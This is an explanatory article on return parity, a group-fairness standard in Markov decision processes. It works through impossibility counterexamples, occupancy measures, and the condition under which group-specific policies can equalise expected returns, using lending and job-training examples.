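# When no policy can equalise expected returns between groups in Markov decision processes

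## Markov decision processes and equal expected return between groups

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each decision can change the situation in which the next one is made. Return parity is a fairness standard for such models that requires two groups of people to receive the same total reward, on average, over the whole run of decisions. Chi, Shen and colleagues proved in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that no policy can meet this standard for some pairs of groups.

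Equal expected return between groups is a standard from the study of group fairness, which compares how an automated system treats populations such as men and women. Most of that work concerns single decisions, such as the verdict on one application. Researchers moved to MDPs because decisions have later effects. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may weaken the applicant's finances and therefore their next application. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2021) starts from the finding that a fairness rule can harm the minority it should protect if it ignores even one step of feedback.

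### The parts of the model

Repeated lending can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each period a person applies for a loan and a bank approves or refuses it. The state is what the bank knows about the applicant at that moment, such as a credit record, and the actions are approval and refusal. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The reward is a number assigned to each pair of state and action. A starting distribution gives the chance of each state in the first period, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in the past that still matters.

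Wen and colleagues build a loan model of this kind. The state is two numbers, α and β, which summarise the bank's belief about the applicant's chance of repaying. The mean of that belief is α/(α+β). A repaid loan adds one to α and a default adds one to β. A refusal adds a fixed amount τ to β, because they assume that refusal lowers a person's ability to repay later loans. If an applicant starts at α = 2 and β = 2, the estimated chance of repaying is 50 per cent. A repaid loan raises it to 60 per cent, a default lowers it to 40 per cent, and a refusal with τ = 0.5 lowers it to about 44 per cent.

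Return parity in its usual form assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed whatever policy the bank follows, which is a real restriction. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that a group which a lender keeps rejecting will gradually stop applying. They therefore let the transitions depend on the lender's policy. They argue that adding the application rate to the state would not easily fix the problem, because the lender does not observe that rate directly.

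A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, but Wen and colleagues prove that under a fairness constraint the best policy may have to randomise.

### Discounting and expected return

A reward that arrives t periods from now counts γ^t times its face value. The return is the sum of all rewards after this reduction:

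r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the reward is 1 in every period forever and γ = 0.9, the return is G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …. Everything after the first term is 0.9 times the whole series, so G = 1 + 0.9G, which gives 0.1G = 1 and G = 10, of which the first ten periods contribute about 6.5. In general, a constant reward c has the return c/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the same stream of 1s has a return of 100, so a return is hard to interpret without knowing the discount factor.

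The expected return, J(π), is the decision-maker's average return when following policy π, taken over the randomness in starting states, transitions and actions.

Suppose a lender keeps a cruder record than the one above, with every applicant in either good or poor standing. The lender approves everyone in good standing and nobody in poor standing. A borrower repays with probability 0.8 and stays in good standing, but one who defaults is in poor standing from then on. The applicant receives a reward of 1 for each loan, and γ = 0.9. The expected return V from good standing is 1 for the current loan plus, with probability 0.8, the same expected return discounted by one period. Hence V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V = 1/0.28, or about 3.57. The expected return from poor standing is 0.

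### The occupancy measure

There is a second route to the same number, and proofs about fairness in MDPs lean on it heavily. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) × Σₜ γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at time t)

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. For the applicant who starts in good standing, the share of "good standing, approve" is 0.1 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 0.1/0.28, about 0.357. The remaining 0.643 falls on "poor standing, refuse". The expected return is then a sum of rewards weighted by these shares:

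J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a)

Here that is 10 × (0.357 × 1 + 0.643 × 0), which is 3.57 again.

This form is useful because the return is linear in ρ, though not in the policy. For every state, the share of time spent there must equal (1−γ) times its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states. In the example, the equation for good standing is 0.357 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.357. These equations are also linear, and any non-negative shares that satisfy them come from some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the total share of s. When the model is known and finite, Wen and colleagues can therefore find the best fair policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

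### Two groups, one model or two

Chi and colleagues give each group an MDP of its own. The two share their states, actions and discount factor. They may differ in where people start, in how their states change, and in the rewards they receive. Any one of these differences can open a gap while the lender applies exactly the same rule to everybody, as the lending example shows:

| What differs | Group A | Group B | Return of A | Return of B |
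|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 90% start in good standing | 50% start in good standing | 3.21 | 1.79 |
| Transitions | repays with probability 0.8 | repays with probability 0.6 | 3.57 | 2.17 |
| Rewards | a loan counts 1 | a loan counts 0.5 | 3.57 | 1.79 |

(In the lower two rows everyone starts in good standing.)

The other approach uses a single MDP and includes the group in the state. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) splits each state into a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, and everything else, such as a credit score. It assumes that the attribute never changes, so the model consists of two parts with no transitions between them, and each part is one group's MDP. Two separate MDPs can be combined into one by attaching the group label to every state and weighting each group's starting distribution by its share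 of the population. Conditioning on the label recovers the separate MDPs. Each group's expected return is the same in both forms, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

For their linear programme, Wen and colleagues add the assumption that both groups have the same transitions, which rules out the middle row of the table. Satija and colleagues drop that assumption and give the example of credit-worthiness that evolves differently in different populations.

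### Return parity

Write J_A(π_A) for the expected return of group A under the policy that applies to it, and J_B(π_B) likewise for group B. The return gap is the absolute difference between the two. Chi and colleagues say that the groups satisfy ε-return parity if

|J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_B)| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose. Exact parity means ε = 0. In the top row of the table the gap is about 1.43, so the lender's rule passes at ε = 1.5 and fails at ε = 1. If the lender approved every application, each group would have a return of 10 and the gap would vanish.

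Wen and colleagues, like Satija and colleagues, call nearly the same condition demographic parity, but they measure returns on different scales. Wen and colleagues multiply every return by 1−γ, which turns it into an average reward per period, so a tolerance of 0.05 in their units is 0.5 in those of Chi and colleagues when γ = 0.9. Satija and colleagues add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of periods. Wen and colleagues also define a narrower version, equal opportunity, which compares only people who start out qualified. It uses the same formula with different starting distributions. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends group fairness constraints to systems that learn several tasks at once.

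"Demographic parity" has an older meaning as well, namely that a system chooses the favourable action equally often for both groups, and some work on sequential decisions keeps it. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the difference in action rates at each time step and averages these differences over time. That can diverge sharply from a comparison of totals. Imagine a bank that lends only to group A in odd periods and only to group B in even ones. After twenty periods everyone has had ten loans, and the undiscounted totals are equal, yet the step-by-step measure stands at 1, its maximum. (With γ = 0.9 and no end date, the group that goes first has a return of 5.26 against 4.74.)

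*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also imposes its limit at every step, but on the average benefit to each group rather than on action rates themselves. A per-step limit of this type is stricter than a limit on the return gap. If the difference in average reward never exceeds ω, the return gap cannot exceed ω/(1−γ), but a small return gap is compatible with large differences that cancel over time. Whether later compensation makes early hardship fair is a moral question. Using return parity means accepting that it does, with γ determining how much later reward offsets an early loss.

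Fairness can also be defined without comparing groups. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, survey many competing definitions of fairness in reinforcement learning, where systems learn policies from rewards by trial and error. One definition, from 2017, forbids a system from favouring one action over another unless the favoured action's long-term reward is higher. This definition does not refer to groups, so a policy that satisfies it can leave a gap of any size between their expected returns.

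### Whose reward

So far the reward has been 1 for each loan an applicant obtains, regardless of the chance of repayment. A bank would count its profit instead. Suppose it lends one unit at 30 per cent interest and loses the whole unit on a default. A loan to a borrower who repays with probability 0.8 earns the bank 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 on average. If people in poor standing repay only half the time, each loan to one of them costs the bank 0.35 on average.

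Parity concerns the applicant's reward. Satija and colleagues therefore use two reward functions. The policy should maximise expected return in the decision-maker's reward, while the gap between the groups' expected returns in the applicants' reward stays within a limit. Wen and colleagues also separate the two. The rewards coincide in some problems, such as when everyone involved only wants to reach a destination quickly.

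Chi and colleagues use one reward for both purposes and maximise a weighted average of the two groups' returns. Blandin and Kash (2024) object to this practice in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*. They note that a loan default hurts lender and borrower by different amounts, and that the judge and the defendant want different things in criminal sentencing, so a measure of group fairness should follow the group's objective. The objection is weaker for the recommender systems on which Chi and colleagues ran their experiments, because the reward there can stand for user satisfaction. It is stronger for their other example, predictive policing, where the reward is the ratio of crimes the police discover to crimes the system predicts. Two districts could have equal ratios while one suffers far more from the policing.

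Even after identifying the right people, a modeller must choose what to count. Wen and colleagues count the offer of a loan. Blandin and Kash use the applicant's qualification, such as a credit score. Palit and colleagues use wealth, which in their model grows only if the borrower repays, so a loan that ends in default is worth nothing to the person who received it. A policy can satisfy parity in one of these quantities and badly violate it in another.

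### Group-specific and shared policies

The definition of return parity lets π_A and π_B differ. Such group-specific policies may treat the same state differently depending on the group, so two applicants with identical records can have different chances of approval. In the single-MDP model, a group-specific policy uses the group label as an input. A shared policy ignores the label, so π_A = π_B. It gives applicants with identical records the same chance of approval, but approval rates can still differ between groups because their records may differ.

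The top row of the table shows how much can depend on whether the lender may use group-specific policies. Suppose that a loan to someone in poor standing never restores a good record, and that the lender still approves everyone in good standing. With group-specific policies, it can leave group A's rule unchanged and approve about 17 per cent of poor-standing applications from group B, which gives both groups an expected return of 3.21. Under a shared policy, it must approve the same fraction q of poor-standing applications from both groups. The gap in expected return is then 1.43 × (1−q), which closes only when q = 1. At that point the lender approves everyone and loses 0.35 on each loan to a person in poor standing.

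A shared policy is a pair of identical group-specific policies, so if no group-specific pair achieves parity, no shared policy can. However, a group-specific pair may achieve parity even when no shared policy does.

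## The two-state counterexample

Chi and colleagues prove their impossibility result, Proposition 3.1, with a model in which the decision-maker's choices have no effect. They show that for any constant c > 0, there are two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor whose return gap is at least c under every pair of policies π_A and π_B. The policies may be group-specific, which is the most freedom the definition of return parity allows.

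### The proof

Take two states, s₁ and s₂, and any set of actions. Both states are absorbing, which means that a person who is in one of them stays there for ever, whatever the decision-maker does. If T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, then

T(s₁ | s₁, a) = 1 and T(s₂ | s₂, a) = 1 for every action a.

Each period in s₁ brings a reward of c(1−γ), and each period in s₂ brings 0, again for every action. Everyone in group A starts in s₁ and everyone in group B starts in s₂. The expected returns are

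J_A = c(1−γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c(1−γ) × 1/(1−γ) = c

J_B = 0

Neither line depends on the policy, so the return gap is c for every pair of policies, and ε-return parity is impossible for every ε below c. This also holds for policies that randomise or use a person's whole history, because no action affects either group's expected return.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the reward in s₁ is 1 per period. A closed pension scheme that pays each member 1 a year for ever and admits nobody new works the same way. If everyone in group A is a member and nobody in group B is, the returns are 10 for group A and 0 for group B. The administrators can make choices such as which forms to send, but these don't change the gap of 10, so no policy can meet even a tolerance of 9.99.

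The result holds "for any constant c" because the proof chooses c first and then sets the rewards to match it. The gap in any single model is still bounded. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, so the gap cannot exceed that either. In the example, the gap equals this maximum under every policy.

### What each assumption does

Rewards in the example depend only on the state, so the decision-maker cannot change anyone's return within a state. If s₂ had an action with a reward of 1, the decision-maker could always choose it for group B, and both groups would have a return of 10. If s₁ had an action with a reward of 0, parity would also be possible, with a return of 0 for both groups.

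Because the states are absorbing, the decision-maker cannot move people between them. If some action led from s₂ to s₁, group B could lose only the first period's reward, and the smallest possible gap would fall from 10 to 1.

The starting distributions create the gap, though they need not be as extreme as in the proof. Suppose shares p_A of group A and p_B of group B start in s₁. At γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the returns are 10p_A and 10p_B, so the gap is 10 × |p_A − p_B|. Shares of 90 and 50 per cent give a gap of 4 under every policy. The lending example in the previous section had the same starting shares, but the lender could close the gap by approving everyone, because the reward was a loan, which the lender could offer in either state.

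The factor 1−γ only sets the scale. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per period is enough for a gap of 10.

This single example refutes the claim that parity is always available, but it gives no evidence about how often parity is unavailable in lending or policing. The result is obvious here because the decision-maker has no influence, but parity can also be impossible when actions affect rewards. Suppose that, depending on the action, rewards range from 0.9 to 1 in s₁ and from 0 to 0.1 in s₂. Group A's return then lies between 9 and 10 and group B's between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least 8 under every policy.

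The groups in Chi and colleagues' example have the same rewards and transitions, and differ only in where they start. A member of group B who started in s₁ would receive exactly what a member of group A receives there. An inequality that existed before the first decision is therefore enough to rule out parity, even if nothing in the model treats the groups differently afterwards.

### Transitions alone

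The counterexample also works when both groups start in the same state. Let both start in s₁, where the reward is 1 per period, and let the reward in s₂ be 0 and γ = 0.9. Members of group A always stay in s₁. Members of group B move to s₂ with probability 0.1 after each period and never return. As before, actions have no effect.

Group A's return is 10. Group B's return V follows from the same kind of equation as the borrower's in the lending example:

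V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

The gap is about 4.74 under every policy. Multiplying the reward in s₁ by c/4.74 makes the gap c, so this version also proves Proposition 3.1. For c = 10, the reward is about 2.11 per period, and the returns are 21.1 and 11.1.

In the first period, both groups are in the same state and receive the same reward, so an audit would find no disparity. After ten periods, only about 35 per cent of group B is still in s₁, and after twenty periods about 12 per cent. The expected return at the start includes these later losses, which is the reason for measuring fairness over the whole run of decisions.

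*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, which is about learning fair policies, assumes the same setting as these two examples. The groups share their rewards but may have different starting distributions and transitions. In one of its test problems, only the transitions differ. An agent tries to swim along a line of seven states, and both groups start at the left-hand end but have different probabilities of moving between states.

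The algorithm for that setting needs a policy that is already fair, with a return gap strictly below the tolerance, from which it can safely collect data. Whether such a policy exists depends on the environment. The model there runs for a fixed number of periods H without discounting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the tolerance can be at most H. In Chi and colleagues' example, with a reward of 1 in s₁, the gap over H periods is H under every policy, so no policy meets the requirement at any tolerance the model permits. If group B instead drops out at 10 per cent per period, the totals over twenty periods are 20 for group A and about 8.8 for group B, so no policy meets the requirement at any tolerance up to about 11.2.

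### Rewards alone

If the groups have different rewards, one state is enough for a counterexample. Everyone starts and stays in that state. Each period, members of group A receive a reward of 1 and members of group B receive 0.5, whatever the action. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 5, so the gap is 5 under every policy.

In a remark on one of their later theorems, Chi and colleagues warn that if the groups' rewards differ drastically, it may be impossible to ensure parity by adjusting only the policies and the time each group spends in each state. The one-state model is an example. Both groups spend all their time in the same state, and the gap remains even when they share a policy. When Chi and colleagues design algorithms, they assume that the two reward functions are at least approximately the same.

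This example is weaker evidence of unfairness than the other two because it depends on comparing rewards across groups. If the numbers 1 and 0.5 are wages in the same currency, the comparison is straightforward. If they are satisfaction ratings, members of group B may be using the lower part of the scale, in which case doubling their numbers would correct the measurement and remove the gap. The recommender systems that Chi and colleagues tested use people's ratings of films and books as rewards, so a group of stricter raters could have a lower return without enjoying the films or books any less. When the groups share a reward function, rescaling can't remove the gap, because any change of scale applies to both groups.

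### Why two states are the minimum when rewards are shared

Suppose that the groups share their rewards and that the model has only one state. Everyone starts and stays in that state, so the groups have the same starting distribution and the same transitions. They also have the same actions and discount factor by the definition of the problem, so they have the same MDP.

Choose any policy π for group A and copy it for group B. Both groups then have the expected return

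J_A = J_B = 1/(1−γ) × Σ π(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over the actions. The gap is zero. A counterexample with shared rewards thus needs at least two states, and Chi and colleagues' example has exactly two. It also works if there is only one action, so no smaller example exists.

The count depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Suppose the one-state model gives group A a reward of 1 and group B a reward of 0. The same people can be described with two states, one with a reward of 1, where group A starts, and one with a reward of 0, where group B starts. This is Chi and colleagues' example with c = 10 and γ = 0.9. Every person receives the same stream of rewards under both descriptions, but the groups differ in their reward functions in the first and in their starting states in the second.

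We can change the dropout example in the same way, by replacing s₁ with two states that both give a reward of 1 per period, a secure one that nobody leaves and an insecure one that people leave with probability 0.1. If group A starts in the secure state and group B in the insecure one, the returns are again 10 and 5.26, but the groups now share their transitions as well as their rewards. Whether a modeller should do this depends on why members of group B in fact drop out more often. If the cause is the jobs they hold, the job belongs in the state, and a member of group A with the same job would face the same risk. If they drop out more often in otherwise identical circumstances, the difference belongs in the group's transitions. Parity is impossible in both cases, but the two explanations suggest different remedies outside the model.

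### The earlier five-state example

Wen and colleagues had already proved that parity can be impossible, so they have priority for that basic result. They posted their paper in January 2019 as *Fairness with Dynamics*, and a conference published it in 2021 under its present title. Their October 2021 revision, which has the published title, keeps the result as Theorem 2.5, with the proof in Appendix B. Chi and colleagues cite the 2019 preprint for its definitions and algorithms, but describe their own work as the first, to their knowledge, to study the return gap in MDPs.

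Theorem 2.5 has two parts. There is an MDP, and a tolerance ε above zero, for which no policy satisfies parity. There is also an MDP, and a tolerance above zero, for which the best fair policy is not deterministic. Wen and colleagues prove both parts with the same five states and change only one reward. Their majority is group A here and their minority is group B:

| State | Group | Next state | Reward per period |
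|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | A | s₁ | 0 |
| s₁ | A | s₁ for ever | 1 |
| s₂ | B | s₃ after action 0, s₄ after action 1 | 0 |
| s₃ | B | s₃ for ever | 0 |
| s₄ | B | s₄ for ever | 2, or 0 in the impossible version |

Group A starts in s₀, group B starts in s₂, and γ = 1/2. Group A receives nothing in the first period and 1 in every later period, so its return is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under every policy. The only choice that matters in the model is the action in s₂, where each member of group B chooses once.

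Let the reward in s₄ be 2. Group B's return is then 0 if the policy always takes action 0 in s₂, and 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 if it always takes action 1. Both differ by 1 from group A's return of 1, so no deterministic policy achieves parity. (Wen and colleagues multiply returns by 1−γ, so in their units the gap is 1/2 and a deterministic policy fails for every tolerance below that.) But a policy that takes action 1 with probability p gives group B an expected return of 2p, which equals group A's return when p = 1/2. The best fair policy must therefore randomise, whatever the decision-maker wants to maximise.

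Members of group B are split at random. Half end up in s₃ with a return of 0 and half in s₄ with a return of 2, so none of them receives the return of 1 that every member of group A receives. The policy still satisfies return parity exactly, because return parity requires only that the groups' expected returns be equal.

Now let the reward in s₄ be 0. Every state that group B can reach then has reward 0, so group B's return is 0 under every policy, randomised or not. Group A's return is still 1, so no policy achieves parity at any tolerance below 1, or below 1/2 in the units of Wen and colleagues.

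Chi and colleagues' example needs fewer states, but more importantly, its groups share the same rewards. In the five-state model, the groups' rewards differ even in corresponding states. Wen and colleagues label s₁ and s₃ as the same underlying state, one for each group, but it gives a reward of 1 to group A and 0 to group B. The two-state example avoids the objection that the impossibility comes entirely from valuing the same situation differently for the two groups, and that a sensible modeller would never do this.

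The groups' transitions also differ. In the starting state, action 1 takes group B to a third underlying state, while group A goes to the second one whichever action the policy takes. Wen and colleagues designed their linear programme for models where both groups have the same transitions, which excludes this example. In the impossible version, the gap is still 1 if both groups move from the starting state to the second state and stay there, with a reward of 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

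Wen and colleagues also prove, as Theorem 2.7, that a fair policy always exists if the reward depends only on the action. If a policy chooses each action with a fixed probability, whatever the state, everyone has the same expected reward in every period, so the groups have the same expected return. For example, if a loan is worth 1 to any applicant and the lender approves 30 per cent of all applications at random, both groups have a return of 0.3/(1−γ), or 3 at γ = 0.9. The groups' starting points and later changes in their circumstances don't affect this result because the policy ignores them, although the lender may lose a great deal of money as a result.

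In all the impossible cases above, the reward varies with a person's state or group, which breaks the condition of Theorem 2.7. Whether parity can be impossible in a lending model may thus depend on what the modeller counts as the applicant's reward. If the reward is the offer of a loan, as Wen and colleagues assume, some fair policy exists. If it is the applicant's credit score, as in Blandin and Kash, the reward depends on the state and the theorem does not apply.

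## The exact condition when each group can have its own policy

Theorem 2.7 of Wen and colleagues guarantees a fair policy only when the reward does not depend on the state. A more general test applies to any model with finitely many states and actions, provided that the decision-maker may use a different policy for each group and that its choices for one group don't limit its choices for the other. Each group g has a lowest and a highest achievable return, m_g and M_g, and for every value in between there is a policy that gives the group exactly that return. Exact parity is therefore possible if and only if the intervals [m_g, M_g] for the two groups overlap.

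### Why the achievable returns form an interval

Take a single group with starting distribution μ and transitions T. Its occupancy measure ρ is non-negative and satisfies the flow equations introduced earlier, one for each state s′:

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) ρ(s,a)

Every policy produces a solution of these equations. The argument also needs the converse, that every solution comes from a policy, which Wen and colleagues prove as follows. Start from any non-negative ρ that satisfies the flow equations, and let d(s) be its total for state s. Define a policy by π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/d(s). Substituting d(s)π(a|s) for ρ(s,a) turns the flow equations into

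d = (1−γ)μ + γP_π d

where the matrix P_π moves the distribution of people forward by one period under π. The eigenvalues of γP_π have size at most γ, which is below 1, so I − γP_π is invertible and the equation has exactly one solution. The shares of time that π really produces satisfy the same equation, so they must equal d, and ρ is the occupancy measure of π. If d(s) is zero, the division fails, but then nobody reaches that state under π. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore lets the policy be arbitrary there.

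The set of solutions is closed, and it is bounded because the shares add up to 1. It is also convex, because a weighted average of two solutions satisfies the same linear equations. The set is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses this known result as a lemma.

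Expected return is linear in ρ. A linear function on a polytope has its minimum and maximum at corners, so deterministic policies attain both m_g and M_g. For any c between these returns, averaging the two policies' occupancy measures, with weight (c − m_g)/(M_g − m_g) on the better one, gives a return of exactly c. The average is also in the polytope, so some policy produces it.

Policies that use a person's whole history don't widen the interval, because each has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected return, as some policy that depends only on the current state.

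### The condition and the smallest possible gap

With group-specific policies, the decision-maker can pick a point in each interval independently. Exact parity needs a number that lies in both intervals, and such a number exists if and only if m_A ≤ M_B and m_B ≤ M_A. In general,

smallest possible gap = max(0, m_A − M_B, m_B − M_A)

To see why, suppose m_A is greater than M_B. Under any pair of policies, group A receives at least m_A and group B at most M_B, so the gap is at least m_A − M_B. Using the worst policy for group A and the best policy for group B gives exactly this gap. The same argument applies with the groups exchanged, and m_A − M_B and m_B − M_A can't both be positive.

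Parity with a tolerance ε is possible exactly when the smallest possible gap is at most ε. In the two-state counterexample, each interval is a single point, c for group A and 0 for group B, so the formula gives a smallest possible gap of c.

The formula assumes that the decision-maker may randomise. Deterministic policies that depend only on the current state give each group a finite list of possible returns instead of an interval. These lists may have no number in common even when the intervals overlap, as in the five-state example, where group B could receive 0 or 2 but not 1.

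### An investment example

Suppose a public agency works with people who all start without steady work, a bad state with a reward of 0. Steady work is the good state, with a reward of 1 per period, and nobody leaves it. In each period the agency can invest in a person who is still in the bad state, for instance by paying for training. As before, γ = 0.9.

If a person rises to the good state with probability q per period, the expected return V from the bad state satisfies V = 0.9 × (q × 10 + (1−q) × V), because the good state is worth 10. Solving for V gives

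V = 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q)

V increases with q, so a group's lowest return comes from never investing and its highest from always investing.

| | Group | q without investment | q with investment | Achievable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 8.18 |
| | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 4.74 |
| Case 2 | A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6.43 to 8.18 |
| | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 4.74 |

In case 1, the ranges overlap from 0 to 4.74, so parity is possible. The highest return both groups can share is 4.74, which the agency reaches by always investing in group B and limiting group A's return to the same level.

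The averaging recipe shows how to hold group A to 4.74. The weight on "always invest" is 4.74/8.18, or about 0.579. Group A spends 18.2 per cent of its discounted time in the bad state under that policy, and all of it there under "never invest". In the weighted average, 10.5 per cent of discounted time falls on "bad state, invest" and 42.1 per cent on "bad state, do not invest". The probability of investing in the bad state is therefore 10.5/(10.5 + 42.1), or 0.2. This makes sense because members of group A then rise with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per period, the same as in group B.

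Averaging the action probabilities directly would give the wrong answer. If the agency invested in group A half of the time, the group's return would be 6.92, not half of 8.18. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) derives a formula for this conversion in problems that measure return as a long-run average instead of a discounted total. Like the calculation above, the formula weights each policy by how often it visits the state where the two policies differ.

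The agency could also toss a weighted coin once for each member of group A, then always invest in 57.9 per cent of them and never in the rest. The average is again 4.74, but the group is split, as in the five-state example, with some members expecting 8.18 and the others receiving nothing.

In larger models, the decision-maker never needs to randomise in more than one state to achieve a target return. The worst deterministic policy can be turned into the best by changing its action in one state at a time, and at some step the return passes the target. As the probability of choosing the new action in that state rises from 0 to 1, the return moves continuously from one side of the target to the other, so some probability gives the target exactly.

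If the agency cannot randomise and must treat everyone in the same state alike, group A's return in case 1 is either 0 or 8.18 and group B's is either 0 or 4.74. Exact parity then requires investing in nobody. A rule that also uses the date can bring the returns close together while still investing in both groups. If the agency waits five periods before investing in group A, that group's return is 4.83, which is 0.09 more than group B's.

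Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) regard maximising a badly specified reward as dangerous, so in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* they design agents that aim for a particular expected total instead of the highest one. Their algorithm sets a target for each step and revises it as events unfold, which keeps the expected total at the value the user chose. It applies to models in which the agent can never return to a state it has left.

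In case 2, members of group A also rise with probability 0.2 when the agency does nothing. No policy can now lower group A's expected return below 6.43 or raise group B's above 4.74, so the gap is always at least 1.69. The agency reaches that minimum only by always investing in group B and never in group A. Unlike in the two-state counterexample, its actions affect both groups, and it can vary the gap between 1.69 and 8.18. The groups also start in the same state and share the same rewards.

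In this example, parity is possible only if group A's rate without investment is no higher than group B's rate with investment. If better training raised group B's rate with investment to 0.2, the two ranges would touch at 6.43, and parity would require the agency to invest in everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

### More than two groups or more than one reward

With K groups, a natural measure of inequality is the largest difference between any two of them. Its smallest possible value is

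max(0, largest m_g − smallest M_g)

Let L be the largest of the intervals' lower ends and U the smallest of their upper ends. If L ≤ U, every interval contains every return from L to U, so all groups can receive the same return. If L > U, the returns of the group whose lower end is L and the group whose upper end is U must differ by at least L − U. No two groups' returns need to differ by more than this, because each interval starts at or below L and ends at or above U, so it contains some point between U and L.

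Suppose a third group with the range 0 to 8.18 joins the two in case 2. The smallest possible gap stays at 1.69, and the third group can receive any expected return from 4.74 to 6.43 without increasing it. The formula also implies that if every pair of groups can reach parity, all the groups can reach it together.

*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* limits the difference in returns between groups on each of several tasks, each with its own reward. It solves for one group's policy while holding another group's returns fixed. The order in which the groups' policies are solved matters even with a single task. In case 1, if group A's return is fixed at 8.18, no policy brings group B's return within 3.44 of it, although parity is possible if group A's policy changes.

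Checking each reward separately is not enough when parity must hold for several at once. Suppose that in every period the agency gives each member of group A either one unit of income or one unit of training, and each member of group B 0.6 units of either. At γ = 0.9, group A's return in income can be anything from 0 to 10 and group B's anything from 0 to 6, and the same ranges apply to training. The ranges overlap for both rewards, but group A's two returns always add up to 10 and group B's to 6, so the groups can't be equal in both. The best compromise is to split each group's total evenly between income and training, which leaves a gap of 2 in each.

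With several rewards, parity in all of them is possible if and only if the groups' sets of achievable return combinations share a point. Li and colleagues prove that this set is a convex polytope in a discounted MDP if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. Dima and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their models. With one reward, each polytope is an interval, which gives the original condition.

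### Computing the answer

Solving each group's MDP twice, once for its highest return and once for its lowest, gives the smallest possible gap. The second calculation is the same as the first with the sign of every reward reversed. For K groups, this means solving 2K ordinary MDPs without fairness constraints.

Standard methods are fast enough for models of moderate size. Value iteration repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it needs 44 rounds to reduce the error by a factor of 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 459 when γ is 0.99. Policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it, typically converges in 5 to 10 rounds whatever the value of γ. An approximate answer can be conclusive, because if every computed endpoint is within δ of its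 true value, the computed gap is within 2δ of the true gap.

These calculations show whether parity is possible, but not which fair policy is best for a decision-maker with aims of its own. Wen and colleagues answer that question with a linear programme. They use the single-MDP form, with the group label in the state. Let R be the decision-maker's reward, r the reward of the people affected, and p_g group g's share of the population. The unknowns are the occupancy measure ρ and a number c:

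maximise 1/(1−γ) × Σ R(s,a) ρ(s,a)

subject to ρ ≥ 0, the flow equation for every state, and

(1/p_g) × Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a) = c for every group g

The last sum runs over the states with group g's label. Dividing by p_g converts shares of everyone's time into shares of the group's own time. Because c is an unknown, solving the programme gives both the common level and the policy.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the programme yields an optimal fair policy if and only if a fair policy exists. If the constraints are contradictory, parity is therefore impossible, and a solver can detect this in polynomial time. To measure how far away parity is, one can relax the equality constraints so that the groups' expected returns may differ by at most t, and minimise t.

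Wen and colleagues assume identical transitions, but their proof only requires that nobody changes group. The programme therefore also works for the investment example, where the groups rise at different rates.

Theorem 2.7 is consistent with this condition. If the reward depends only on the action, and in the same way for both groups, then the two groups have the same interval, from (lowest reward)/(1−γ) to (highest reward)/(1−γ).

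A weaker condition is also sufficient. Suppose there is a number k such that every state, for either group, has an action with a reward of at least k and another with a reward of at most k. The decision-maker can then randomise between the two actions to give everyone an expected reward of k in every period, so both groups have a return of k/(1−γ). Wen and colleagues use policies with the same expected reward in every state to get a guarantee that does not depend on the transitions. The condition is not necessary. In case 1 of the investment example, the reward is 0 in the bad state and 1 in the good state whatever the agency does, so no such k exists, but parity is still possible.

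### Who gains and who loses

In case 1, parity at 4.74 gives group B nothing it would not have received anyway. The agency could have invested in all of group B's members without a fairness rule, and the rule only reduces investment in group A. The same is true whenever the groups do not compete for resources and the planner cares only about their returns.

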